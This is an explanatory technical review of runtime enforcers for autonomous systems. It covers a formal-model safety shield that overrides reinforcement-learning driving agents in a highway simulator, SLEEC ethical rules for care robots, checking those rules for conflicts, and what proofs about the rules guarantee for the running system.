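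The model's test for whether the right lane is free covers only vehicles ahead of the ego car, because the observation contains no others. It therefore ignores a faster car coming up from behind in that lane, which a human driver would normally take into account. The model also has no rule for the left lane. If the agent proposes LANE_LEFT while the gap in its own lane is in the middle band and the right lane is occupied, the enforcer lets the proposal through without checking whether the left lane is clear.

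RSS includes a formula for sideways distances, but it requires values, such as the greatest sideways acceleration, that the case study does not supply. Bombarda and colleagues therefore use a car's sideways position only to determine its lane. A car counts as driving straight when it is within 0.1 metres of the position assigned to its lane, and a car changing lanes occupies both lanes. They left more complex multi-lane situations to future work.

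The enforcer does not act while the ego car is changing lanes, so that its decisions are based on a stable picture of the traffic, or when the observation contains no car ahead in the ego car's lane. The lane rule is therefore never enforced on a car that is alone in the left lane, and moving that car to the right is left to the agent.

### When the safe distance is longer than the view

For the Go super safe rule, Bombarda and colleagues replace the current speeds in the formula with the worst possible ones. They assume the ego car is at top speed and the front car is stationary, so the term for the front car's braking distance disappears. With a top speed of 40 metres per second and the constants from the worked example, the bound is 245 metres at 1 Hz and 201 metres at 2 Hz, whatever the cars' actual speeds.

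With a view of 200 metres and a car length of 5 metres, the largest visible gap is 195 metres, so the guard holds for every visible car in the lane. The rule was meant to enforce a very cautious distance, but it tells the ego car to slow down whenever any car is visible ahead in the lane. An ego car travelling at 10 metres per second gets the SLOWER action even if the car in front is 190 metres away and pulling away.

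The limited view also affects Go safe, though less often. At 1 Hz, an ego car travelling faster than about 35 metres per second needs more than 195 metres to stop behind a stationary car, so the RSS distance is already violated if the stationary car first appears at the edge of the view. At 2 Hz, this happens above about 39 metres per second. No enforcement rule can remove this limit, because it comes from the sensors. The remedy would be a lower speed limit when the road ahead appears empty, but the enforcer is inactive then.

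### A proxy around the agent

Bombarda and colleagues built the enforcer as a proxy that passes messages in both directions between the agent and the driving simulator. The agent still receives the original, rescaled observation, while the Observation Processor prepares absolute positions and speeds for the ASM. The Enforcer component communicates with the Asmeta simulator.

The other components prepare and record the experiments. A Configuration Manager reads the number of lanes and the policy frequency from a file, a Model Uploader loads the chosen Asmeta model, and two more components save the measurements and logs.

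### Checks before the first drive

Before running the enforcer on the highway, Bombarda and colleagues tested the models with scenarios and then tried to prove that the rules behave as intended. Each scenario sets the monitored functions step by step and states the expected output, and together the scenarios covered all the rules. In one for the Faster model, the output is SLOWER for a few steps while the gap is too small, then changes to FASTER once the front car has moved far enough away. AsmetaV, the tool that replays scenarios, has no built-in way to compare real numbers approximately, so they had to write expected distances with all their decimal digits or program a tolerance themselves.

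They used the model checker nuXmv for the proofs because the distances are real numbers, which gives the models infinitely many states. They first wrote the properties in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for statements about sequences of states, in two forms: "it is always true that φ implies ψ" and "it is always true that φ implies ψ in the next state". The checker could not prove either form. This does not mean that it found a violation, because a checker may fail to reach any verdict on models with infinitely many states.

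They then restated the properties as invariants, which nuXmv can handle with an algorithm called IC3. Instead of following the model through longer and longer runs, IC3 looks for a stronger condition that holds at the start and that every single step preserves. With this method they proved three invariants of the Faster model:

- If the gap is at most the RSS distance, the next output is SLOWER.
- If the gap is larger than the RSS distance multiplied by the Go fast factor, the next output is FASTER.
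- If the gap is between these two thresholds, the next output is the action that the agent proposed.

The invariants refer to the next output because an ASM's updates take effect in the following state. Together they cover every gap, so they fully describe the enforcer's response as long as the car stays in a single lane. They do not cover collisions or the car's motion, which need a separate argument. The first invariant would be false for KeepRight, where a car that is too close moves right instead of slowing down whenever the right lane is free.

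### 1,200 simulated drives

Bombarda and colleagues tested both supplied agents, the base agent and an adversarial agent that had been rewarded for crashing, with and without the enforcer. On a single lane, each agent drove without enforcement and with each of the SuperSafe, Slower and Faster models. On three lanes, each drove without enforcement and with the KeepRight model. They repeated these 12 combinations at 1 and 2 Hz and ran each of the 24 resulting configurations 50 times.

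Each run ended with a crash or after 100 simulated seconds. The case study specifies 40 seconds, but the base agent's driving on the single lane got worse over time, and the longer runs made this measurable. Each table cell gives the values for 1 Hz and 2 Hz, in that order, and distances are averages per run.

| Road and agent | Enforcement model | Crashes in 50 runs | Distance (km) | Actions changed |
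|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single lane, base | None | 0 / 0 | 0.97 / 0.99 | – |
| | SuperSafe | 0 / 0 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 14.7% / 14.6% |
| | Slower | 0 / 0 | 0.89 / 0.98 | 21.1% / 15.5% |
| | Faster | 0 / 0 | 1.44 / 1.45 | 40.3% / 32.5% |
| Single lane, adversarial | None | 50 / 50 | 0.08 / 0.08 | – |
| | SuperSafe | 0 / 0 | 1.34 / 1.32 | 63.0% / 59.0% |
| | Slower | 0 / 0 | 1.47 / 1.48 | 51.0% / 50.5% |
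| | Faster | 0 / 0 | 1.47 / 1.47 | 51.0% / 50.5% |
| Three lanes, base | None | 4 / 6 | 1.97 / 1.96 | – |
| | KeepRight | 0 / 0 | 2.01 / 2.03 | 48.6% / 46.5% |
| Three lanes, adversarial | None | 50 / 50 | 0.35 / 0.44 | – |
| | KeepRight | 1 / 0 | 1.97 / 2.04 | 50.2% / 48.2% |

The agents crashed in 210 of 400 runs without enforcement and in 1 of 800 with it. Most of the difference comes from the adversarial agent, which crashed in all 200 of its unenforced runs. The base agent never crashed on the single lane, so the enforcer had no crashes to prevent there. On three lanes, the base agent crashed in 10 of 100 runs without enforcement and in none of 100 with KeepRight. If the enforcer made no difference, the chance that all ten crashes would fall in the unenforced runs would be less than 1 in 1,000. This is the best evidence in the experiment that the enforcer helps an agent that is trying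 to drive well.

No runs crashed under SuperSafe, but the base agent covered only 80 metres in 100 seconds at 1 Hz and 60 metres at 2 Hz. According to Bombarda and colleagues, the base agent slows to a halt when it has no car in view, and SuperSafe lets the traffic ahead drive out of view sooner than the other models do. The enforcer then switches off and the ego car stops. These runs counted as safe, although a stationary car on a motorway is a hazard to the traffic behind it. The adversarial agent covered 1.34 kilometres under SuperSafe because it accelerates whenever the enforcer allows it.

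"Go fast safely" solves the base agent's problem by keeping the car ahead in view. At 1 Hz, it raised the distance the agent drove from 0.97 to 1.44 kilometres, but overrode 40 per cent of the agent's decisions. The adversarial agent drove 1.47 kilometres under the same rules. The two agents had opposite aims but drove almost equally far, which suggests that the Faster model determined most of the driving on the single lane.

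For the adversarial agent under Slower and Faster, the enforcer changed 51.00 per cent of actions at 1 Hz and 50.50 per cent at 2 Hz, with a standard deviation of zero. Since this agent always tries to speed up, every unchanged action was presumably FASTER and every changed one SLOWER. That makes 51 SLOWER and 49 FASTER in the 100 decisions at 1 Hz, and 101 and 99 in the 200 decisions at 2 Hz. In both cases the target speed ends two steps, or 10 metres per second, below where it started. The car then follows slower traffic by alternating between the two commands, at an average of just under 15 metres per second. The enforcer keeps the car safe but does not make it drive smoothly, and the experiment did not measure comfort.

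The right-lane rule had mixed effects. The adversarial agent drove 0.09 kilometres per run in the right lane without enforcement, and 0.83 at 1 Hz and 0.89 at 2 Hz with it. The base agent, which had learned to prefer the right lane, dropped from 1.79 to 1.34 kilometres at 1 Hz and from 1.58 to 1.49 at 2 Hz. Bombarda and colleagues explain that the enforcer moves right only when the lane is completely free. The distance rules probably contribute to the drop, because they replace any action the agent proposes, including LANE_RIGHT. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.87 kilometres for the base agent under enforcement at 1 Hz, almost two-thirds of the average.

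### The one crash

The only crash under enforcement happened on three lanes at 1 Hz with the adversarial agent. Bombarda and colleagues traced it to the limit of four vehicles per observation. Four cars in other lanes were closer to the ego car than the next car in its own lane, so the observation did not include the car ahead and the enforcer was inactive. The car ahead appeared only when the ego car overtook one of the four, and by then the ego car, which could change its action only once a second, was too close to avoid a crash.

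No rule in the enforcement model was at fault, and the three proved invariants would not have helped, since they concern only the distance that the model receives. The enforcer receives the same input for a hidden car as for an empty lane.

Bombarda and colleagues ran this configuration 50 times at 2 Hz, then 50 more, without a crash. They conclude that the higher frequency solved the problem but acknowledge that rare failures may still occur. The higher frequency lets the enforcer react sooner once the hidden car appears, but the blind spot is the same at both frequencies. Always including the closest car in the ego car's lane in the observation would remove this cause of crashes, but would require changing the case study's interface.

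### The cost of each decision

Enforcement took the most time with the adversarial agent on the single lane at 2 Hz, under the Slower model. It added an average of 6.07 seconds per run, or about 30 milliseconds for each of the 200 decisions. This includes the web request, the ASM step, and starting and stopping the model. At 1 Hz, the same combination took 2.92 seconds for 100 decisions, almost the same time per decision. Converting the observations took a further 20 to 30 per cent of that time. Bombarda and colleagues left this out of the overhead because they also needed the converted values for their measurements when the enforcer was off.

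Enforcement slowed the simulation noticeably, though they call the overhead negligible. A run of the base agent on the single lane at 2 Hz took 12.0 seconds without enforcement and 18.7 with Slower. For a car on the road, what matters is the share of the time between decisions that the enforcer uses, which is 30 milliseconds out of 500, or 6 per cent. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 0.9 metres in those 30 milliseconds. The delay could not cause a crash in the experiment because the simulated traffic waits while the enforcer computes. In a real car, the delay would count towards the response time, which in the worked example lengthens the RSS distance at 2 Hz by about 2 metres.

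These averages come from a laptop-class processor and do not show how long the slowest decision took. A single request that took longer than half a second would leave the car without a new action, which matters more on a road than a steady 30-millisecond delay.

### How much 100 runs without a crash can prove

If each run has the same independent probability p of ending in a crash, the probability of 100 runs without a crash is (1 − p)^100, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3 per cent. On that assumption, the 100 clean runs at 2 Hz rule out a crash rate above about 3 per cent per run at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. They do not rule out a rate of 1 per cent, because a car with that rate would still complete 100 runs without a crash 37 per cent of the time.

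The claim that the higher frequency solved the problem is harder to support with these numbers. At 1 Hz, one of the 50 runs ended in a crash. If frequency made no difference, a single crash in the 150 runs would still have a one-in-three chance of occurring at 1 Hz. The case for 2 Hz depends on the inspection of the crash and the RSS formula, which both explain why a shorter response time should help.

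The runs are also short. One hundred of them add up to 2.8 hours of driving, so a crash rate of 3 per cent per run is about one crash an hour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours, and prove that testing cannot easily confirm such a low rate. If a system fails with probability p per trial, where p is below 0.1, there is at least a 13.5 per cent chance that 1/p trials will show no failure. They estimate that demonstrating a fatality rate 1,000 times lower than that of human drivers would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

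The calculation for the 100 runs also assumes that they sample the dangerous situations the car might meet. In several single-lane configurations, the enforcer changed the same number of the adversarial agent's actions in each of the 50 runs, which suggests that the runs differed little. They used the simulator's ordinary traffic, in which Prebet and colleagues found that the cars ahead very rarely brake hard. The RSS distance is meant to keep the car safe when the car in front makes an emergency stop, which seldom, if ever, happened in these runs.

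## How can rules with exceptions be enforced, and changed during operation?

The highway enforcer has a handful of rules about distances and lanes, and Bombarda and colleagues wrote guards that exclude one another so that no two rules apply at once. Rules of social conduct are harder to write this way because most have exceptions, and some exceptions have exceptions of their own. For example, a care robot should open the curtains when a patient asks. If the patient is undressed, it should leave the curtains closed and explain why. If the patient is also highly distressed, it should open them after all.

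In 2022, Townsend and colleagues proposed a method for collecting such rules, which they call SLEEC rules after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them. Ethicists, lawyers, engineers and people who know the setting start from principles such as privacy or autonomy and ask which of the machine's capabilities affect those principles. They then draft a default obligation, such as "when this happens, do that", and add "unless" clauses until nobody raises a new concern. Each "unless" clause has a condition and usually an obligation that replaces the default.

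An exception can also cancel an obligation without replacing it. In *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026), a firefighting drone sounds an alarm when its operator starts the camera. If a person is nearby, it flies home instead to avoid making a loud noise near them. If the drone also measures a temperature above 35 degrees Celsius, which suggests a fire close by, the rule requires no action.

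### What "unless" means

The everyday word is ambiguous. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" suggests that she stays away when she is in Rome, but a speaker can add, without contradiction, that she may then join remotely. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, therefore follow the philosopher W. V. O. Quine and give "φ unless ψ" only the meaning "if not ψ, then φ". The phrase "in which case χ" adds "if ψ, then χ". With these definitions, the curtain rule becomes three separate rules:

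```
asks and dressed                       → open the curtains
asks and undressed and not distressed  → keep them closed and explain
asks and undressed and distressed      → open the curtains
```

Exactly one line applies whenever a patient asks. In general, a rule has a trigger C₀ with a default obligation O₀, followed by exceptions C₁, C₂, … with obligations O₁, O₂, …. Obligation Oᵢ applies if C₀ to Cᵢ all hold and the next condition does not, so an exception has no effect unless every exception before it also holds.

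Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, read the clauses differently: the outermost exception whose condition holds determines the response, whether or not the earlier ones hold. The two readings differ only in where the brackets go, and Troquard and colleagues mention the other bracketing in a footnote. The choice doesn't affect the curtains, because the default and the last exception both open them, but for other rules it can change what happens to a patient.

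### A training session under rule S2

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) uses the chained reading for a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre. The robot helps patients with diabetes keep to a diet and an exercise programme, and nine SLEEC rules constrain its behaviour. Rule S2 applies during training, whenever the patient is not exercising.

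Suppose a patient finishes all the repetitions and sits down. No exception applies, so the robot waits one minute and shows the next exercise. A second patient stops after six of ten repetitions, and the robot offers encouragement. If that does not help, it asks on its screen how the patient would like to continue, perhaps with a longer rest or some water. A third patient stops early, does not resume after encouragement, and reports a painful knee. The robot tells this patient the session is suspended and alerts a nurse.

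The table adds three situations in which the two readings of "unless" give different results.

| Situation | Too few repetitions | Robot has encouraged | Physical problem | Chained reading | Outermost exception wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes the exercise | No | No | No | Next exercise | Next exercise |
| Stops early | Yes | No | No | Encourage | Encourage |
| Stops early despite encouragement | Yes | Yes | No | Ask for input | Ask for input |
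| Stops early despite encouragement, in pain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Alert nurse | Alert nurse |
| Finishes the exercise, in pain | No | No | Yes | Next exercise | Alert nurse |
| Stops early, in pain | Yes | No | Yes | Encourage | Alert nurse |
| Finishes after encouragement | No | Yes | No | Next exercise | Ask for input |

Under the chained reading, the robot gives the next exercise to a patient who completes the current one but hurts a knee. De Sanctis and colleagues ordered the clauses this way so that the robot can tell a lack of motivation from a physical problem before it interrupts a session. They add that severe problems belong in the robot's ordinary mission software, outside the SLEEC rules. Milder problems still fall under the rules, and the robot would encourage a patient with a sore knee to carry on. Under the other reading, the robot handles pain better but questions a patient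 who has just done what it asked. A separate rule for pain would avoid both faults.

The mealtime rule S5 has the same weakness. Its last clause alerts a nurse if the patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia, which is dangerously low blood sugar. In the chain, this clause applies only to a patient in REM sleep. A patient at the same risk who is awake but not ready to eat gets a reminder instead.

### From clauses to guards

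In an abstract state machine, each obligation is a rule and the conditions are guards. De Sanctis and colleagues added a reusable construct to Asmeta, `r_SLEEC`, which takes the conditions and obligations as arguments and nests them. For S2, the result is equivalent to this:

```
if isTrainingTime(timeOfDay) and not userExercising then
   if not fewerExerciseRepetitions then r_showNextExercise
   else if not userEncouraged then r_encourage
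   else if not userPhysicalIssues then r_askUserIntent
   else r_notifySessionEndAndAlert
   endif endif endif
endif
```

The first line also contains the rule's scope, the period or setting in which it applies. The construct joins the scope to the trigger with "and", so S2 has no effect at mealtimes. Scopes let engineers group rules by activity or place.

Obligations can have two kinds of time limit. AFTER delays an obligation, as with the minute's rest before the next exercise. WITHIN sets a deadline and a substitute obligation. For example, the robot tries to wake a sleeping patient gently for a meal and alerts a nurse if it hasn't succeeded in five minutes. The machine only writes the limit to an out function, so the software that carries out the obligation has to do the timing.

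On the highway, conflicting commands produce an inconsistent update, which the simulator reports. The care robot has a separate output for each capability, so if one rule requires it to open the door and another to close it, both outputs become true and the machine continues normally. The simulator can detect such a clash only if engineers have listed the incompatible pair as an invariant, such as "never open and close the door in the same step".

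### What counts as ethical behaviour for the enforcer

De Sanctis and colleagues call their whole method SLEEC@run.time. It resembles the safety framework that Bonfanti and colleagues built for medical devices, but it divides states by their ethical standing. The robot is in the ethics-respectful region when no SLEEC rule is triggered. It enters the ethics-critical region when a rule's condition holds, and returns to the ethics-respectful region by carrying out the obligation. It enters the ethics-disregarding region, from which it cannot return, if it has no rules, if the rules miss a principle or a function, or if it fails to carry out an obligation.

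The terms "critical" and "respectful" mean less here than they do in ordinary use. A patient who rests after finishing an exercise triggers S2, which puts the robot in the critical region although nothing is wrong. If a patient suffers in a way that no rule covers, the enforcer cannot distinguish this state from a respectful one. De Sanctis and colleagues assume that the rule set is complete. The care robot has no measure of failure independent of its rules, whereas on the highway an observer can count collisions whatever the enforcer's rules are.

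The enforcement subsystem has three parts, arranged in a MAPE-K loop. A monitor turns sensor data into the conditions that the rules need, such as whether the patient is exercising. The model itself contains the 26-degree threshold for a room that is too warm. When a condition changes, the enforcer requests one step of the model from the Asmeta simulator through a web interface, as on the highway. An executor translates the resulting obligations into tasks. The robot runs these before anything it had planned, as soon as it reaches a stable point where it can switch safely. The enforcer therefore acts when the situation changes, whereas the highway enforcer inspects each proposed action.

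### Changing the rules while the robot works

The simulator executes the model containing the rules, so an engineer can upload a new version while the rest of the subsystem keeps running. The medical framework could change only invariants during operation, whereas SLEEC@run.time replaces the whole model, so engineers can add, remove or reorder clauses. If the rehabilitation centre wants the robot to alert a nurse whenever a patient reports pain, a new model is enough because the condition and the obligation both exist already. A rule about dizziness would also need a way to detect dizziness, and programmers would have to connect it to the monitor.

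De Sanctis and colleagues loaded a model, ran test cases and compared the results, but none of their experiments replaced a rule in the middle of an activity, when trouble is likely. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system that is tracking a patient's vital signs outdoors when a new consent profile takes effect that permits only partial tracking. The new profile forbids the current activity, but stopping it would defeat the goal of monitoring the patient, so the controller comes to a standstill. Calinescu and colleagues list adapting rules during operation without losing the guarantees established beforehand as an open research challenge. Until someone solves it, each new version of the rules needs the same checks as the first.

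### Finding conflicts between rules

Those checks matter because people with different training write the rules, and rules that look sensible alone can conflict. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a home-care robot that must call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another rule requires a call within four minutes if a person is on the floor, but forbids calling for four minutes if the person does not assent. If a person falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later, the robot must call within three minutes of the fall but must not call until four minutes after it. Shortening the ban to one minute removes the conflict, because a two-minute deadline that starts after the fall always ends after the ban does.

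The repaired rule still has a worse fault, because an unconscious person cannot assent and so the robot would never call for help for the people who need it most. Calinescu and colleagues call this over-restrictiveness, meaning that the rules prevent the robot from doing something it is there to do, even though no two of them conflict. Their remedy limits the ban to people who are responsive and refuse, so the robot needs a new capability to check whether someone responds.

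Two kinds of tool search for these faults. One translates the rules into a process algebra, a notation for systems that react to events over time, and compares them in pairs. The other examines the whole set at once. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, translate the rules into first-order logic and use a solver to search for possible sequences of events. If no sequence that triggers a rule can satisfy the whole set, the rule conflicts with the others in every situation. If removing a rule permits no new behaviour, the rule is redundant. If the solver finds a sequence that obeys every rule but still contains a harm that someone has described, the rules are insufficient.

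Conflicts are best repaired first because they can hide other faults. Suppose two rules about an event A always contradict each other. No sequence containing A can then obey both, so a third rule that starts with "when A" excludes no additional sequences and appears redundant, as *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) points out. An engineer who deleted the third rule would lose one that is needed once the conflict is resolved.

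Faults are common in practice. Feng and colleagues report 62 issues in 233 rules, which eight people, including lawyers, philosophers and engineers, wrote for nine systems. In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) report 40 issues for a study with the same number of rules, without explaining the difference. They also improved the tool's explanations and tested them with a philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer. All four worked faster with the new version, partly because it also autocompleted what they typed. The explanations helped less with insufficient rule sets, where the user has to work out which rule is missing.

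De Sanctis and colleagues check their models with Asmeta's tools, using random simulation against the invariants and a review for common modelling errors. They leave the details to another publication. These methods suit the clash over the door, which occurs within one step. They would probably miss a clash like the one over the smoke alarm, because the machine clears its obligations at every step and leaves the timing to other software.

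### What the experts reviewed

De Sanctis and colleagues asked four academic experts whether the nine rules were correct and matched their assigned principles, and whether any were missing. They revised the rules after each interview. One expert's comments led to the rule that the robot should encourage a patient who complains of tiredness, unless the patient prefers to exercise in silence. Another expert's comments led them to split the rule for starting a session, so that the patient could decide whether the door stays open in a warm room.

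The experts disagreed about why the rules forbid sharing a patient's data without consent. Two thought the clause protected the patient's autonomy, while one saw it as a legal requirement. De Sanctis and colleagues adopted the legal interpretation. The choice of principle does not affect the robot's behaviour, because the principles are notes beside the rules and the robot does not compute with them.

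All four experts worked in fields related to computer science and had published on SLEEC rules. De Sanctis and colleagues chose them by convenience sampling, meaning they were easy to reach. They interviewed no patients or nurses, the people the rules affect. They acknowledge that the experts' opinions may have been subjective and that the rules may be incomplete or incorrect.

### 750 correct decisions

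In the main test, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 cases with random values for the conditions and worked out the expected obligations from the meaning of the rules. The subsystem produced the expected result in all 750. They used a small wheeled robot, the Turtlebot 4, in place of the care robot. A program supplied the conditions and recorded the actions in place of real sensors and motors.

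The result is good evidence that the translation into an ASM is correct and that the components pass messages properly. It is not evidence that the rules are sensible, because the expected answers come from the same rules. For example, the published rule S1 says that when a patient who cares about privacy is ready to train and the room is too warm, the robot should ask for permission to keep the door open, unless it has not asked for permission, in which case it should do nothing. If the robot followed this literally, it would never ask, and the session would never start. "Has not asked" is probably a slip for "has already asked", and the executable model may contain the right condition. But a test with expected answers from the literal wording would count doing nothing as correct. The slip also remained after the four interviews. A check for over-restrictiveness could have found it if someone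 had stated that such a patient must be able to train.

The delay was small for a robot that converses with people. The table gives the times for the 750 cases in milliseconds. Each row includes the time in the row below it.

| Part measured | Average | Maximum | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole subsystem, from changed condition to received obligation | 76.1 | 104 | 93 |
| Enforcer | 43.6 | 297 | 56 |
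| Asmeta simulator | 1.68 | 64 | 8 |

The enforcer's maximum delay is longer than the whole subsystem's because the subsystem's figure covers only cases in which the robot received an obligation, and many changes of condition lead to none. The simulator accounts for about 2 per cent of the average delay and took far less time per step than in the medical cases. This comparison is rough because the models and computers differ, but it suggests that the formal model itself need not be slow.

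To test larger rule sets, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 110 artificial models with 10 to 60 rules and 2 to 20 clauses per rule, and ran 50 cases on each. The simulator's running time grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses. It stayed below 300 milliseconds for about half of the models. A model about the size of the care robot's took 3 milliseconds, and one about the size of a published set of 39 driving rules took 15 milliseconds. Handwritten rule sets are therefore unlikely to cause a noticeable delay.

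De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The first cases in each run were slower, probably because the Java-based simulator was still starting up. They used a single arrangement of computers in a controlled setting, so the timings may not carry over to other installations. The growth estimate also depends on the artificial models they generated.

They also demonstrated rule S2 on ARI, a humanoid robot, which showed an exercise and asked for input at the right moments. They report no trial with patients. The ARI version does not yet implement time limits, so it cannot enforce the one-minute rest or the five-minute deadline for waking a patient.

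### Written rules and learned behaviour

De Sanctis and colleagues conclude that the method "effectively ensures" that the system adheres to ethical principles. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that the enforcer selects the obligations the written rules prescribe. People still have to choose the principles, turn them into rules and check the rules for conflicts and gaps. Troquard and colleagues, whose logic the enforcer follows, state that the whole system still needs a comprehensive ethical review.

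The experiments also provide little evidence about learned controllers. The 750 cases bypassed the robot's own perception, and the ARI demonstration triggered display and speech modules that programmers had assembled from the robot's built-in functions. The enforcer overruled a trained policy on the highway, but it did not do so in either of these tests. De Sanctis and colleagues expect their method to work alongside learning-based systems because it is separate from the robot's decision-making, but they have not tried this. Calinescu and colleagues propose using the rules first to label training data with permitted and forbidden behaviour and then as guardrails at run time.

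In a real care robot, learned components would matter most in the monitor, which has to determine whether a patient is distressed, in pain or asleep. Calinescu and colleagues suggest using deep learning to detect whether a fallen person responds. The enforcer cannot check these answers. If a classifier misses one painful knee in ten, the robot fails to alert the nurse in those cases, even if every guard in the model is correct.

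## What does a proof about the rules guarantee about the running system?

Bombarda and colleagues proved that their highway model outputs SLOWER whenever the gap to the car in front is at most the RSS distance. The proof does not show that SLOWER makes the car brake hard enough, so it does not guarantee that the car never collides, which is what a passenger wants to know.

The proof's guarantee extends only to the output because the enforcement model contains no physics. Positions and speeds enter the model as monitored functions, and the model checker lets them take any value at every step. The three proved invariants would hold even if cars could jump backwards. A proof about collisions needs a description of how cars move and an argument that connects each decision with the next.

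### From one decision to the next

The usual argument is an induction. It shows that a condition holds at the start and that every decision preserves it, so the condition holds however long the drive lasts. For car-following, the condition is that the ego car could still stop behind the car in front if both braked now:

```
gap ≥ v_r² / (2·β_min) − v_f² / (2·β_max)
```

The stopping gap is the right-hand side, or zero if that is negative. It equals the RSS distance for a response time of zero. In the earlier example, with the ego car at 30 metres per second, the front car at 25 and all rates at 5 metres per second squared, the stopping gap is 27.5 metres and the RSS distance for a one-second response time is 92.5 metres.

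Suppose the condition holds at some decision on a single lane. The gap is then in one of two ranges:

- If the gap is larger than the RSS distance, the enforcer may let any action through. The RSS distance leaves exactly enough room for the worst case, so the ego car can still stop in time at the next decision.
- If the gap is at most the RSS distance, the enforcer outputs SLOWER. If the ego car then brakes at β_min or harder, the point where it would come to rest does not move forward. The front car's resting point cannot move back, because the formula already assumes that this car brakes as hard as possible.

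In the example, suppose the gap is 92.5 metres when the worst case begins. After one second, the ego car has driven 32.5 metres and reached 35 metres per second, while the front car has driven 22.5 metres and slowed to 20 metres per second. The gap is now 82.5 metres, which equals the stopping gap for the new speeds, so braking is just sufficient.

The RSS distance for the new speeds is 157.5 metres, far more than the actual gap. Bombarda and colleagues count a car closer than the RSS distance as already outside the safe states A(Σ). But their rule compares the present gap with the present RSS distance, so it allows FASTER at 93 metres, although the car may be about 75 metres short of the RSS distance a second later. The definition and the rule would agree if A(Σ) instead contained every state in which the ego car can still stop, because the rule preserves that weaker condition.

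Prebet and colleagues checked an argument of this kind with a theorem prover for the car in the written specification. Besides a starting position from which the ego car can still stop, the argument has four premises:

- Actuation: SLOWER makes the car brake at β_min or harder as soon as the enforcer issues it.
- Timing: the enforcer makes a decision at least once per response time.
- Sensing: the gap and the speeds that the enforcer receives are the real ones.
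- Traffic: the front car never brakes harder than β_max, and no other car enters the gap.

### What SLOWER does to the car

The actuation premise is false in some states of the simulator, because SLOWER only lowers a target speed and a car still below the new target speeds up. The cause is the simulator's low-level speed controller, for which highway-env's *Control*, a page of the simulator's documentation, gives this formula:

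```
a = K_p · (v_target − v)
```

The acceleration a is proportional to the difference between the target speed and the actual speed v, and the gain K_p sets how strongly the car reacts. When SLOWER lowers the target by 5 metres per second, a car already at its target speed brakes, but the braking fades as the car approaches the new target. The car therefore loses less than 5 metres per second in the first second, whatever the gain. If β_min is 5, as in the example, a single SLOWER is too weak.

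The shortfall grows if the agent has been accelerating, because the target speed rises faster than the car's speed. Suppose, for illustration, that K_p is 1 per second and the agent issues four FASTER commands from a steady speed. With one decision per second, the car is then 2.9 metres per second below its target. SLOWER puts the target only 2.1 metres per second below the car's speed, so the car starts braking at 2.1 metres per second squared. With two decisions per second, the car has less time to catch up and is 6.7 metres per second below its target. SLOWER then leaves the target 1.7 metres per second above the car's speed, so the car keeps accelerating. If K_p were 2 per second, the car would brake at 4.3 metres per second squared in this second case.

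A higher policy frequency therefore shortens the RSS distance and weakens the braking from the first SLOWER command after a run of FASTER commands. Later SLOWER commands make up for this, since at 2 Hz they lower the target speed by 10 metres per second every second, twice as fast as at 1 Hz. This does not help the induction, which requires full braking from the start.

SLOWER also has no effect at the lowest target speed. According to Farama Foundation's *Actions*, part of the simulator's documentation, speed changes are unavailable at the lowest and highest speeds, and choosing an unavailable action has the same effect as IDLE. The default target speeds in Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.controller* are 20, 25 and 30 metres per second, so an enforcer could issue SLOWER indefinitely and the car would never drop below 20. The case study's agents use a scale that starts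 at 0, so their cars can stop.

Bombarda and colleagues almost certainly used the version of SLOWER that lowers the target speed, because they ran the supplied agents and their five action names match those in the Farama Foundation's documentation for the action type that changes target speeds and lanes. They state eleven modelling assumptions, including ones about rescaled observations, vehicle length and lane positions, but none about how the car carries out a command. They therefore assume, without stating it, that the car brakes at β_min when the model outputs SLOWER.

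Their enforced cars nevertheless crashed only once in 800 runs, probably because the cars ahead rarely braked hard, which left most of the safety margin available to absorb the weak braking. Prebet and colleagues ran a sharper test, in which the front car brakes hard while the enforcer is active. They used a car that brakes directly, and neither of their two enforcers allowed a crash in 1,000 runs.

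To get that car, they switched the simulator to an action type that sets the acceleration itself and trained new networks. They warn that this setting is easy to get wrong because the simulator takes a pair of limits. If an engineer supplies a list of accelerations instead, it spreads the available actions between the first two entries. With the list −5, 0 and 5, for example, the car could brake or coast but never accelerate. Another repair would keep the simulator unchanged and add the target speed to the enforcement model. Every command passes through the enforcer, so an ASM could track the target in a controlled function and brake earlier when the target is far above the actual speed.

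### The time between decisions

The timing premise in the model of Prebet and colleagues allows the interval between decisions to vary up to a fixed limit, and the other car may change its acceleration at any moment. The highway enforcer satisfies the premise on a single lane if the computing time is negligible, because its response time equals the interval between decisions.

On a three-lane road, the enforcer is inactive while the ego car changes lanes, so the agent's proposals pass unchecked and the time between two enforced decisions can exceed the response time in the RSS formula. If a lane change took two seconds, the RSS distance in the example would have to be 167.5 metres instead of 92.5. When the enforcer resumes, the car ahead in the new lane may already be too close.

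Bombarda and colleagues warn that their enforcer will sometimes fail, and two of the premises help explain why. Infrequent observations violate the timing premise, and abrupt changes by other vehicles can violate the traffic premise. The warning is consistent with the proof, because the model can correctly output SLOWER every time while the car's situation gets worse.

### What the enforcer receives

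The simulator reports the positions and speeds of the observed cars, and its main sensing fault is leaving cars out. The only crash under enforcement happened because the observation omitted the car ahead. On a real road, the enforcer would also receive inaccurate distances and speeds, because a car estimates them from cameras and other sensors, often with another neural network.

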